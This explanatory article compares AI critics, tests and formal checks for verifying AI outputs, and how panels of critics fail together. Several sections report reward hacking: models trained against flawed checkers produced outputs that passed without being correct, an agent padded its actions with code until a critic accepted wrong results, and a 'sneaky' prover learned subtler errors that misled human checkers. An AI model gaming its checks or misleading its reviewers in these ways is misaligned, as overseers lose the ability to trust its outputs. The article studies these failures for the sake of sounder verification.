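# Sound verification of AI outputs: proofs, tests and AI critics compared

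## What it means for a check to be sound

Verifying an AI output means deciding whether it is correct before anyone relies on it. The output may be a program, a proof, a diagnosis or a plan. The check may be a second AI model that reads the output and gives an opinion, a set of tests, or a program that confirms a formal proof line by line. These methods differ in cost, in the kinds of output they can handle, and in what a pass establishes. Some are right most of the time, while others carry a mathematical guarantee that covers every possible output, including one that a capable system has designed to get through. Computer scientists call a check with such a guarantee sound. AI models now do much of the checking of other AI models, and each of them sometimes errs, which raises the question of whether a chain of such checks can ever be sound.

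### One timetable, three checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses a small example in which a large language model (an AI system that produces text) proposes a conference timetable and claims that it has no conflicts. Every session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and its room, and overlapping sessions may not share a speaker or a room. These rules produce a finite list of requirements, one for each session and one for each pair of sessions with a speaker or room in common. Suppose the list has 200 requirements and the timetable violates exactly one, because Lee is scheduled to give a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and to sit on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45.

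The organizer could ask another language model whether the timetable has conflicts. The model may well detect Lee's overlap, but it may also miss it and produce an equally fluent answer that everything fits. The organizer can judge the answer only by how often the model has been right about other timetables.

Or the organizer could test some cases, such as by comparing the sessions of the ten busiest speakers. Each comparison is exact, and a pass establishes that those ten people have no clash, but it doesn't cover the other speakers, who may include Lee.

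A short program could instead go through all 200 requirements and compare the times. It would find Lee's overlap and any others. If it reports nothing, the timetable has no conflict, provided the list of requirements is complete, the availability records are right and the program does what its writer intended.

### The terms

The *generator* is the system or person that produces the output. The *checker*, which much of the literature calls a verifier, accepts or rejects that output. An *AI critic* is a checker that is itself a model and whose verdict can be wrong. In a *mechanical check*, a fixed program applies rules that do not depend on any model's judgement. The *specification* is the statement of what counts as correct, here the 200 requirements.

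A checker is *sound* if it accepts no wrong output, or accepts each wrong output with at most a stated probability. It is *complete* if it accepts every correct output, or accepts each one with at least a stated probability. The definitions come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful and untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a verifier as sound if, for every input, every wrong answer and every possible prover, it accepts with probability at most *s*, the soundness error. The prover may have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the verifier works.

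It is trivial to make a checker sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. Real checkers lose completeness for more ordinary reasons. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, gives the example of a program that compares answers as strings of characters and so may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

When no guarantee is available, people measure how often a checker is wrong. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Both rates can change with the collection of outputs used to measure them. The false acceptance rate is also different from the chance that an accepted output is wrong. Suppose a generator succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and a checker accepts all correct outputs and 1 percent of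 wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, the checker accepts 100 correct outputs and about 999 wrong ones. Someone who keeps generating until an output passes will therefore get a wrong answer about ten times in eleven.

Soundness is relative to a specification. Substituting a number into an equation is a sound check of the claim that the number is a root, but not of the claim that the equation has no other roots. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) documents this gap in several kinds of AI verification.

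The *trusted base* of a check is everything that must be right for a pass to mean what people take it to mean. For the timetable program, that is the list of requirements, the availability records, the program and the computer it runs on. An error in any of these can make a pass worthless, even if the comparison of times is correct. Yin describes a checker that gave the right verdict on all 42 of its own test cases but failed in use because the model it was checking had given it the wrong subproblems.

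### Why checking can be easier than finding

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives a standard example in which a university has 400 students who want housing, room for 100 of them, and a list of incompatible pairs. Checking that a proposed group of 100 contains no incompatible pair takes at most 4,950 comparisons, one for each pair in the group. Finding such a group may mean searching through some 10^96 possible groups, and no known method avoids an impractical amount of work in every case.

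NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described the question as unsolved on November 28, 2026. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a "warmup" for the main question, according to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The gap between checking and solving is useful in practice even if no one proves that it must exist.

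An overseer is often weaker than the system under review, but it may still be able to check a timetable or a proof that it could not have produced. Amit and colleagues explicitly require the checker to need less computation than an honest generator, since otherwise it could do the work itself.

The asymmetry has limits. An acceptable group of 100 students is obvious evidence that such a group exists, but there is no equally obvious evidence that none exists, and checking that claim could be as hard as the search. Many things people want from AI systems also have no list of requirements to check against. A program can confirm that a timetable has no clashes, but this doesn't show whether the sessions will interest the people attending.

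### Three strengths of guarantee

A given checker accepts each wrong output *y* with probability *a(y)*, taken over only the checker's own random choices. Guarantees of different strength are statements about different features of the function *a*.

An *average guarantee* limits the mean of *a(y)* over wrong outputs from some distribution. A low measured false acceptance rate provides this kind of guarantee, but *a(y)* can still equal 1 for particular outputs if they were rare in the sample. Accuracy scores for generators have the same weakness. Amit and colleagues imagine a student, Bob, whose language model scores 90 percent on algebra benchmarks and tells him that the answer to his question is 42. Because the score is an average over many questions, it does not guarantee that this answer is correct.

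A *bounded guarantee* limits the maximum of *a(y)*, so that *a(y)* ≤ *s* for every wrong *y*, no matter who produced it or why. For example, the organizer can fix the timetable, then draw one of the 200 requirements at random and test it. A timetable with a conflict violates at least one requirement, so the draw exposes it with probability at least 1/200. Even a clever generator can't lower this minimum, because the timetable is fixed before the draw. Passing one draw is weak evidence, but a bad timetable passes *k* independent draws with probability at most 0.995^*k*, which falls below 5 percent at 598 draws.

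That is more work than testing all 200 requirements once. Random checking saves work when a single error in the output makes a large share of the possible checks fail, and much of the theory of interactive proofs consists of ways to arrange this.

An *exact guarantee* means that *a(y)* = 0 for every wrong *y*. The program that tests all 200 requirements provides one, and so do proof assistants, which accept or reject formal mathematical proofs. An exact guarantee requires a specification precise enough for a program to decide whether an output meets it. Exact and bounded guarantees both hold only if the trusted base is correct, so neither covers errors caused by a cosmic ray or a mistyped availability record.

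A checker that makes no random choices either always accepts a given output or never does. Any bound *s* below 1 therefore guarantees that such a checker never accepts a bad output, and a single bad output that it accepts breaks the guarantee. AI critics usually involve some randomness, because language models sample their words, but randomness alone does not help. The organizer's draw is useful because of a proof that every bad timetable fails at least one of the possible draws, and nobody has a comparable proof for a language model's opinion.

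### Why an average can fail under optimization

The false acceptance rate depends on both the checker and the distribution of outputs, and training can change that distribution. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. If the score comes from a checker, the model becomes more likely to produce whatever the checker accepts, including wrong outputs with a high *a(y)*, even if they were rare at the start.

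Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in a controlled experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer, and planted errors in the checker. In one version, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "python". The model began writing Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number presented as its output. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for training with a correct checker. When the required word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent.

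The checker's starting error rate was a poor guide to how much it harmed training. In another version of the experiment, the checker accepted answers within some distance of the true value. Egashira and colleagues then kept only the half of this interval on one side of the true value. The new checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, yet training went worse, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate. Not every flaw gets exploited, since triggers that were rare at the start and occurred with bad answers tended to disappear.

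Random errors behaved quite differently. When the checker flipped verdicts by chance, at rates of 20 or 50 percent, training was slower but ended at about the same accuracy. The arithmetic explains most of this. A correct output passes with probability 1 minus the false rejection rate, and a wrong one passes with probability equal to the false acceptance rate. With both rates at 20 percent, that is 0.8 against 0.2, so correct outputs still score better on average. More to the point, no wrong output does better than any other, and there is nothing for the model to find. Purely random false acceptance is in effect a bounded guarantee with a rather large *s*. (Gupta and Joshi add that random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.)

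These errors were artificial. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied a more natural flaw. They used access policies, which are short lists of rules that allow or block an action. There were 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to compute exactly which features of a situation justify each decision. They trained a model to explain the decisions and scored it with a lenient checker, which rewarded citing enough features but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The exact program also scored every output. By the end of training, the lenient score was 0.940, but the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to add irrelevant features, in one case citing eight when three justified the decision. Training on the exact score for the same number of steps raised that score to 0.871 on average. The lenient checker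 did harm in all ten replication runs, though the amount varied.

The same thing happens by accident. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes a training run in which an agent filled its actions with strings of increasingly complicated code until the AI critic accepted wrong results. An extra check on style stopped this, but it didn't show how many other ways there were to fool the critic.

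Nearly all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs, as Gupta and Joshi point out, so they seldom reflect how a check's error rate changes with the generator. One AI critic in their survey had a false acceptance rate of 0.32, which rose to 0.83 as the generator got stronger. They suspect that fixed-set audits understate how often a model in training finds outputs that exploit the check, but nobody has yet measured this directly.

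### What a clean test run establishes

A checker that rejects all of *n* wrong outputs, sampled independently from some distribution, may still have a false acceptance rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the checker rejects all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With any higher rate, the checker would reject all *n* less than 5 percent of the time. This is the *rule of three*, which says that no failures in *n* independent random trials puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence.

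For *n* = 300 the limit is 1 percent, whether the 300 cases are random inputs that a program handled correctly or operations that a surgeon performed without complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons reporting no complications use the rule for series of more than 30 patients. In smaller samples, the rule slightly overestimates the limit. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), on the evaluation of AI systems, reports a test with no false alarms in 20 trials, where the exact limit is 13.9 percent and the rule gives 15.

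The limit shrinks slowly as clean trials accumulate, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million of them. For this reason, Kaur (2026) finds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that current safety benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare catastrophic ones. The trials must also be independent, and 300 rewordings of one wrong answer may count for little more than one trial.

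The limit holds only for the distribution sampled. Kaur lists a match between test and deployment as a separate condition, which no number of trials can replace. If the 300 wrong outputs came from a generator before training, the 1 percent limit does not carry over to the wrong outputs it produces after a month of training against the checker.

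## How AI critics work and how often they err

An AI critic can read almost anything a person can, such as a proof in ordinary prose or a treatment plan, without anyone first translating it into a formal language or listing its requirements. But the verdict comes from a trained model, so its reliability depends on what the model was trained on and what users ask it to return.

### Kinds of critic

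The simplest critic takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a single score, which estimates how likely the final answer is to be correct. To train it, developers collect many solutions to problems with known answers. A program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the answer key, and the critic learns to predict the label. Researchers call this critic an *outcome reward model* because its score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The labels are easy to produce, but they depend only on the final answer. If two mistakes cancel out, the program still labels the solution correct, and the critic learns to score that kind of reasoning highly.

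A *process reward model* returns a score for each step instead. Training it requires a label for each step, usually from people who read the solutions line by line, which makes the data expensive. Someone must also decide how to combine the step scores into one verdict. Suppose the critic accepts 99 percent of correct steps, makes its mistakes independently, and rejects any solution with a rejected step. It will then reject about 26 percent of correct 30-step solutions, since 0.99^30 is about 0.74. A more lenient threshold for each step would reject fewer correct solutions but accept more wrong steps.

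Other critics write a critique that states what is wrong and where. Developers can train them on flawed solutions whose errors people have described. OpenAI researchers led by William Saunders built early models of this kind in 2022 to help people evaluate AI outputs. Much of the early work used fairly simple tasks, such as summarizing a text, where flaws are easier to identify than in a long technical argument.

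Many critics are general-purpose language models with no special training as critics. The user gives the model instructions, perhaps with a grading rubric or a few graded examples, and asks it to grade an output or pick the better of two. This kind of critic is the quickest to set up, and the user can change the standard by editing a sentence in the instructions. Telling the critic to be strict tends to reduce false acceptances and increase false rejections.

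A critic can also learn alongside the models it judges. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using grade-school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old. Their critic was smaller than the generator, which they call the prover. The critic received a problem and a solution and returned a score between 0 and 1.

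In each round of training, the critic first learned to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using a balanced mixture of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover was then trained by reinforcement learning to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, its reward was highest for correct solutions that the critic scored highly, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that the critic scored highly. In the next round, the critic trained on the new attempts to fool it.

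The critics became harder to fool as the rounds went on, including by kinds of attack not used in training. The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler. People checking solutions under time pressure judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds and the sneaky prover's work less accurately, so the procedure that strengthened the critic also produced a model better at misleading people. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a prover trained for correctness alone.

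Kirchner and colleagues borrow the word "soundness" from interactive proofs but weaken it in two ways. Their definition covers only provers from the same family of models as the helpful one, and their experiments test for a low false acceptance rate against attacks that used a limited amount of search. They also prove that perfect soundness and completeness correspond to an equilibrium of the game in which the critic commits to a strategy, the provers respond as well as they can, and no player gains by changing. But the theorem assumes provers that could implement any function from problems to solutions, and training real neural networks is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. The guarantee for the trained critic is therefore an average, measured on harder cases than usual.

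### Testing critics on known flaws

To measure how often a critic errs, researchers need outputs they already know are right or wrong. To judge a written critique, they also need to know what the flaw is, because a critic can reject a bad solution for a reason unrelated to the actual mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of such cases in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language.

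The researchers obtained the flaws in several ways. For medicine, language models answered exam questions chosen to be hard for models, and clinicians annotated the mistakes that occurred naturally. For graduate-level science questions, experts wrote the flawed solutions. For questions that require applying a mathematical theorem, the researchers had a model write both correct and flawed solutions. Experts labelled the law, surgery and Lojban answers sentence by sentence. The researchers also set aside questions that annotators found ambiguous, which reduced the medical set from 319 cases to 222.

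Each critic had to decide whether a solution was correct and, if it wasn't, identify the error. A Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic then judged whether the critic's description of the error matched the expert's. This made the test practical at that scale, but the measurement now also relies on the judgment of a second AI critic.

The paper's main results combine false acceptances and false rejections into one number, the *F1 score*. If a critic accepts *C* correct solutions and *A* flawed ones, and rejects *R* correct ones, then F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *A* + *R*). A perfect critic scores 1. The score alone does not show how the errors divide between *A* and *R*, but combined with the numbers of correct and flawed solutions, it limits the possible values of both.

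On the science questions, which had 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions, the best model scored 0.799. If it rejected no correct solutions, then *C* = 191, and solving for *A* gives about 96 false acceptances, half of the flawed solutions. If it accepted no flawed solutions, the same score means it rejected about 64 correct ones, or a third. The model's actual errors lie somewhere between these extremes. The table gives the same calculation for other parts of the collection. A critic cannot reach both limits in the same row.

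| What the critic judged | Best F1 score | F1 for accepting everything | False acceptance rate, at most | False rejection rate, at most | Flaws correctly identified by the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam solutions | 0.937 | 0.437 | 5% | 12% | 80% |
| Graduate science solutions | 0.799 | 0.667 | 50% | 33% | 69% |
| Solutions applying a theorem | 0.872 | 0.667 | 29% | 23% | 87% |
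| Python programs | 0.981 | 0.666 | 4% | 4% | not measured |
| Sentences about surgery | 0.936 | 0.814 | 30% | 12% | 82% |

The medical and surgical scores are almost identical, yet the surgical score is consistent with a false acceptance rate six times as high. Most of the surgical sentences were correct, so a critic that accepted everything would have scored 0.814. Anyone who wants to rely on a critic's approval needs to know its false acceptance rate, and a high F1 score or accuracy is a poor substitute.

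The newest models in this test date from spring 2025, and current critics probably make fewer of these errors. The gap between detecting that a solution is flawed and identifying the flaw may last longer. On the science questions, GPT-4o separated correct from flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying the flaw. The best critic identified 69 percent of the science flaws unaided. When Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one, it located the first error 79 percent of the time, so a model could recognize some of the missed errors once it knew the right answer.

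Critics had the most trouble with arguments that reach the right conclusion for the wrong reason. One part of the programming set consists of explanations that correctly say whether a program is right or wrong but misstate why. The best model found the error in 40 percent of these explanations, and human experts working alone found it in 26 percent. Some of the cases may be ambiguous, since the experts often disagreed. Still, a critic that mostly looks for wrong conclusions will be of little help with arguments like these, which include flawed proofs of true theorems.

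Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that flaws written for a test may differ from those a model trained to deceive would produce. Even without deception, a critic's error rates can change depending on which model produced the output.

### Judging research proposals

Unlike medical questions, many of the judgements that people would like to hand to AI have no accepted answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell a good AI safety research proposal from a weaker one. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

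The researchers' initial preferences agreed with those of their colleagues only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68 percent among judgements made with "strong" confidence. The benchmark keeps only strong-confidence pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and it limits how often any one proposal appears, which left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the resulting labels 77 percent of the time. They combined scores from different people for this estimate because often no other single researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where someone had, agreement was 83 percent.

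The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. The rest ranged from about 41 percent upwards, and none was clearly better than chance. Even Fable 5's result is uncertain. With 92 pairs, the standard deviation of a score from random guessing is about 5 percentage points, so 60 percent is roughly two standard deviations above chance. If 19 models guessed independently, at least one would do that well about a third of the time. Fable 5's score also rose from 48 to 60 percent as it used more reasoning, and from 46 to 58 percent when it had to score each proposal separately, which is some further evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

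No model came close to the 77 percent estimated for the researchers, and some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. On the 74 pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 percent. A better prompt could therefore close part of the gap.

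A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The study's schedule gave the people about ten minutes per proposal for reading and discussion combined, which supports the objection for them. The models had no web search and usually wrote no more than a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). More time might raise both scores by an unknown amount.

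A more serious limitation is that the labels record the researchers' opinions. Nobody carried out the 135 proposed projects to see which taught anyone something useful, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. For the same reason, the 60 percent figure cannot be converted into a false acceptance rate. It does show that critics may be less accurate on judgements that experts find it hard to agree on than on exam questions.

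### Why a flaw is easier to trust than an approval

When a critic flags a division by zero in line 14 of a proof, a reader can check that line. If the objection is right, it no longer matters how often the critic is wrong, or even whether it picked the line by luck, because the reader's confidence rests on the line itself.

An approval amounts to the claim that no step contains an error. It doesn't point to a particular step, so the reader can confirm it only by checking every step, which is the work the critic was supposed to save. The housing example had the same imbalance. A reader who accepts an approval without redoing the work must rely on the critic's error rate.

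Suppose that 90 of 100 claimed proofs of a famous conjecture are wrong, and that a critic finds a genuine flaw in 80 percent of the wrong ones and never objects to a correct one. Any critic is unlikely to do this well. It exposes 72 wrong proofs, and this evidence is conclusive because a reader can confirm each flaw. It also approves the other 28 proofs, of which 18, or about two in three, are wrong.

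A long proof posted online in November 2026 shows how useful finding flaws can be. The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, and the generalized version makes the same kind of statement about a large family of related functions. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had worked on a proof of the generalized version for about 12 years, without using AI, and had a 940-page draft. *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) made the draft public on November 20. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, wrote that Brian Conrad, an expert who had been studying the draft closely for months, had given extensive feedback and that it was "so far looking good".

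According to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* (2026), a Chinese news report, Masullo knew the draft contained many errors and had planned to revise it for about another year before releasing it. Vakil published it early because Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had that same day announced a proof produced with the company's model Claude.

About eight hours later, Vakil added a note that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of different AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The mathematician John Baez collected the reports. One important calculation appeared to be wrong, and an inference elsewhere did not follow. The part that should have derived the final conclusion contained only placeholder text, and the central theorem was neither fully stated nor proved. Conrad told reporters that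 the manuscript was undergoing major revision.

These reports were valuable because other people could check them. Anyone can open the file and see that a section is missing, and a specialist can redo a calculation without reading all 940 pages. The models reduced a search that would take an expert months to a short list of places to look. The episode does not provide an error rate, because nobody has published how many false alarms readers discarded before writing to Vakil or how many errors the models missed. The draft also had known gaps from the start. If the models had found nothing, that result would have added little to Conrad's already favorable opinion.

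A flaw in a proof also does not show that the theorem is false. Authors can often repair a faulty step, and this theorem does have a proof, by Alpöge and Claude.

A critic's written objection has less of an advantage when it is hard to confirm. Redoing a calculation may take a specialist a week, and a critic that lists 50 supposed errors, of which two are real, may waste more time than it saves. In some fields the objection is a matter of opinion. When the researchers in TASTE discussed their scores, some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, which the other could point out on the page. Others concerned how well a technique would work, which rereading could not settle. A critic that returns only a score, such as "0.3", gives the reader as little to check when it rejects an output as when it accepts one.

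### The case for using critics

Critics remain useful because much of the work that needs checking has no formal specification. Masullo's draft was in ordinary mathematical prose, which a proof checker cannot read, and part of the argument was still missing. A critic could read the draft and notice the gap. Critics can also look for gaps in a surgical explanation or a legal argument, where nobody knows how to write every requirement in a form that a program could test.

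The alternative in such cases is usually a human reviewer, who also makes mistakes. On the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, an individual clinician had an F1 score of 0.548 and correctly described 34 percent of the flaws, while the best model had an F1 score of 0.937 and correctly described 80 percent. A panel of clinicians, like the one that established the correct labels, might have done much better than one clinician, but panels are expensive, and few organizations could assemble one for every AI answer. A critic can read every output and pass the suspicious ones to people, who can spend their time on its specific objections.

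Users can also improve a critic by substituting a stronger model, without redesigning the check. In *FindTheFlaws*, o3 was clearly better than older models at several tasks. Progress is less certain where there are no reliable answers to learn from. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models at long practical tasks in the summer of 2026, but both scored near chance on TASTE. Extra reasoning did not reliably help either. Of the models that Baig and colleagues tested with different amounts of reasoning, only Fable 5 improved both at comparing two proposals and at scoring them one at a time.

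## What a chain of critics can guarantee

One remedy for a critic that sometimes errs is to ask several and accept an output only if none objects. Such a panel usually accepts fewer wrong outputs than each member would alone. But it is sound only if every wrong output has a known minimum chance of failing the checks, and nobody has proved this for AI critics. Measurements of current models suggest that nearly all of them miss some of the same mistakes.

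### When every critic must accept

Suppose that each of *k* critics accepts a wrong output with probability *q* and rejects a right one with probability *r*. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that one critic's mistake makes the next critic's no more likely. If all *k* must accept, the panel passes wrong outputs at the rate *q*^*k* and right ones at the rate (1 − *r*)^*k*. With *q* = 0.2, *r* = 0.1 and *k* = 5, it passes 0.2^5 = 0.00032 of the wrong outputs, or one in 3,125, and 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59 of the right ones. Five mediocre critics would make a very strict panel, though it would throw away two good outputs in five. (A majority vote of the same five would pass 99 percent of right outputs, but also about 6 percent of wrong ones.)

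Now let 2 percent of wrong outputs fool every critic, perhaps because they repeat a mistake that is common in the text all the models learned from. Each critic still accepts the other 98 percent independently with probability 0.2. The panel's pass rate for wrong outputs becomes

*f* = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2^*k*

For five critics this is 0.0203, about 63 times the rate without the blind spot, and even a hundred critics would not get it below 0.02. Testing the critics one at a time would barely reveal the blind spot, because it raises each one's false acceptance rate only from 20 to 21.6 percent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses a formula of this form for how often every model in a pool fails on the same question.

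Running one critic five times, with fresh randomness each time, can also give a false acceptance rate above *q*^5. Let *a(y)* again be the probability that the critic accepts a particular wrong output *y*. That output passes all five runs with probability *a(y)*^5, so the combined false acceptance rate is the average of *a(y)*^5 over wrong outputs. This is larger than *q*^5 unless *a(y)* is the same for every wrong output. Repetition helps with errors the critic makes only on some runs, but not with errors it makes on every run. For example, if a critic always accepts a fifth of wrong outputs and always rejects the rest, its false acceptance rate is 20 percent however many times it runs.

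A chain of *k* critics is sound if each critic accepts any wrong output with probability at most *q*, given everything that happened in the earlier checks, even if the critics are not independent. The probability that all of them accept a wrong output is then at most *q*^*k*, however the generator chose it. Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for a person who questions a language model about a claim, even when the questions depend on earlier answers. They add that an AI critic could do the checking only if its chance of passing a false claim were bounded for every strategy of the generator. Checking one of the 200 timetable requirements at random has such a bound, 199/200.

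Since an output passes only if every member accepts it, a panel passes a given wrong output no more often than its strictest member does. A single sound mechanical check therefore makes the whole panel sound. The AI critics may still catch faults outside that check's specification, but they add nothing to the guarantee.

### What the generator contributes

People who rely on a panel want to know how many of the accepted outputs are wrong, which depends on the generator as well as the critics. If the generator is right with probability *p*, and the panel passes wrong outputs at the rate *f* and right ones at the rate *t*, then the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

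(1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *pt*)

The numerator is the chance that an output is wrong and passes, and the denominator is the chance that an output passes, whether right or wrong. On a hard problem the generator might be right once in 100 attempts, so *p* = 0.01. With five critics and the 2 percent blind spot, *f* = 0.0203 and *t* = 0.59, and about 77 percent of what the panel accepts is wrong. Fully independent critics would reduce this to 5 percent. A sound check has *f* = 0, which makes the share zero for every *p* above zero, so even a very unreliable generator is usable if it can make enough attempts.

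| Critics | Wrong outputs passed, independent critics | Wrong outputs passed, 2% blind spot | Right outputs passed | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong, 2% blind spot and *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21.6% | 90% | 96% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.9% | 81% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.2% | 66% | 76% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 2.0% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.0% | 35% | 85% |
| 20 | below 0.00001% | 2.0% | 12% | 94% |

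The best panel in this example has four critics. Each critic added after the fourth rejects more correct outputs but almost no additional wrong ones, so the accepted outputs get worse on average.

Repeated attempts raise the risk that a wrong output passes. If the generator submits *n* independent wrong outputs, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For *f* = 0.0203, this probability reaches 50 percent at 34 attempts and 87 percent at 100.

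Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied models that retry until an imperfect checker accepts an answer. They used short programming tasks, with each task's standard tests as the checker. They then ran a much larger set of tests to decide whether the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the larger set more often. As a result, some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited retries.

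When Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted points for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. If the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a right one, the best number could be zero. This is partly because tasks that take many attempts are usually hard for the model, so a program that passes on the fiftieth attempt is more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first.

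The models in that study are old, but the ceiling follows from the formula and applies whenever *f* is above zero. Better generators and stricter critics raise the ceiling. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had Gemini 3 Pro revise its proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in response to criticism. With their strictest form of checking, the score rose from 13 to 22 points out of 42, but two of the six final proofs still scored zero.

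The 2 percent in these calculations is a share of the wrong outputs that the generator happens to produce. A generator that searches for outputs the panel accepts can change that share. If it sampled at random, the panel would reject about 49 wrong outputs on average before accepting one. The generator could then submit more like that one, until nearly everything it submits lies in the blind spot. Reinforcement learning does this kind of search automatically, as it did with the model that learned to write "python".

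A panel of critics of any size is unsound if even one wrong output fools all of them. Adding critics may make such outputs harder to find, which helps against a generator with few attempts, but nobody knows how to prove a lower bound on how hard they are to find.

### Evidence that critics fail together

Engineers relied on programs failing independently long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority output. The Airbus A310 used a simpler arrangement for its slats and flaps, with two programs and a system that disconnected if they disagreed.

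Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a well-tested reference program.

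Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But several programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed. The students had also given similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Keeping the students apart prevented copying, but some inputs were harder than others for all of them.

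Redundancy may still be worthwhile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Les Hatton's partial replication also found that failures were not independent, but that Hatton later showed that several versions could still make a system usefully more reliable. Similarly, a panel of critics can be better than its members and still fall far short of *q*^*k*.

Language models often have more in common than those students did, since many learn from similar text and some share an architecture or a developer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate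 models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak critics with strong ones may therefore lower *q* while increasing the overlap among the remaining mistakes.

These are errors in answering questions, whereas a critic checks answers. But if a critic works out its own answer and makes the same mistake as the generator, it will approve the mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason.

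*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, with 51 percent correct compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent.

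For two critics, one number captures how far their errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that both accept a false claim as

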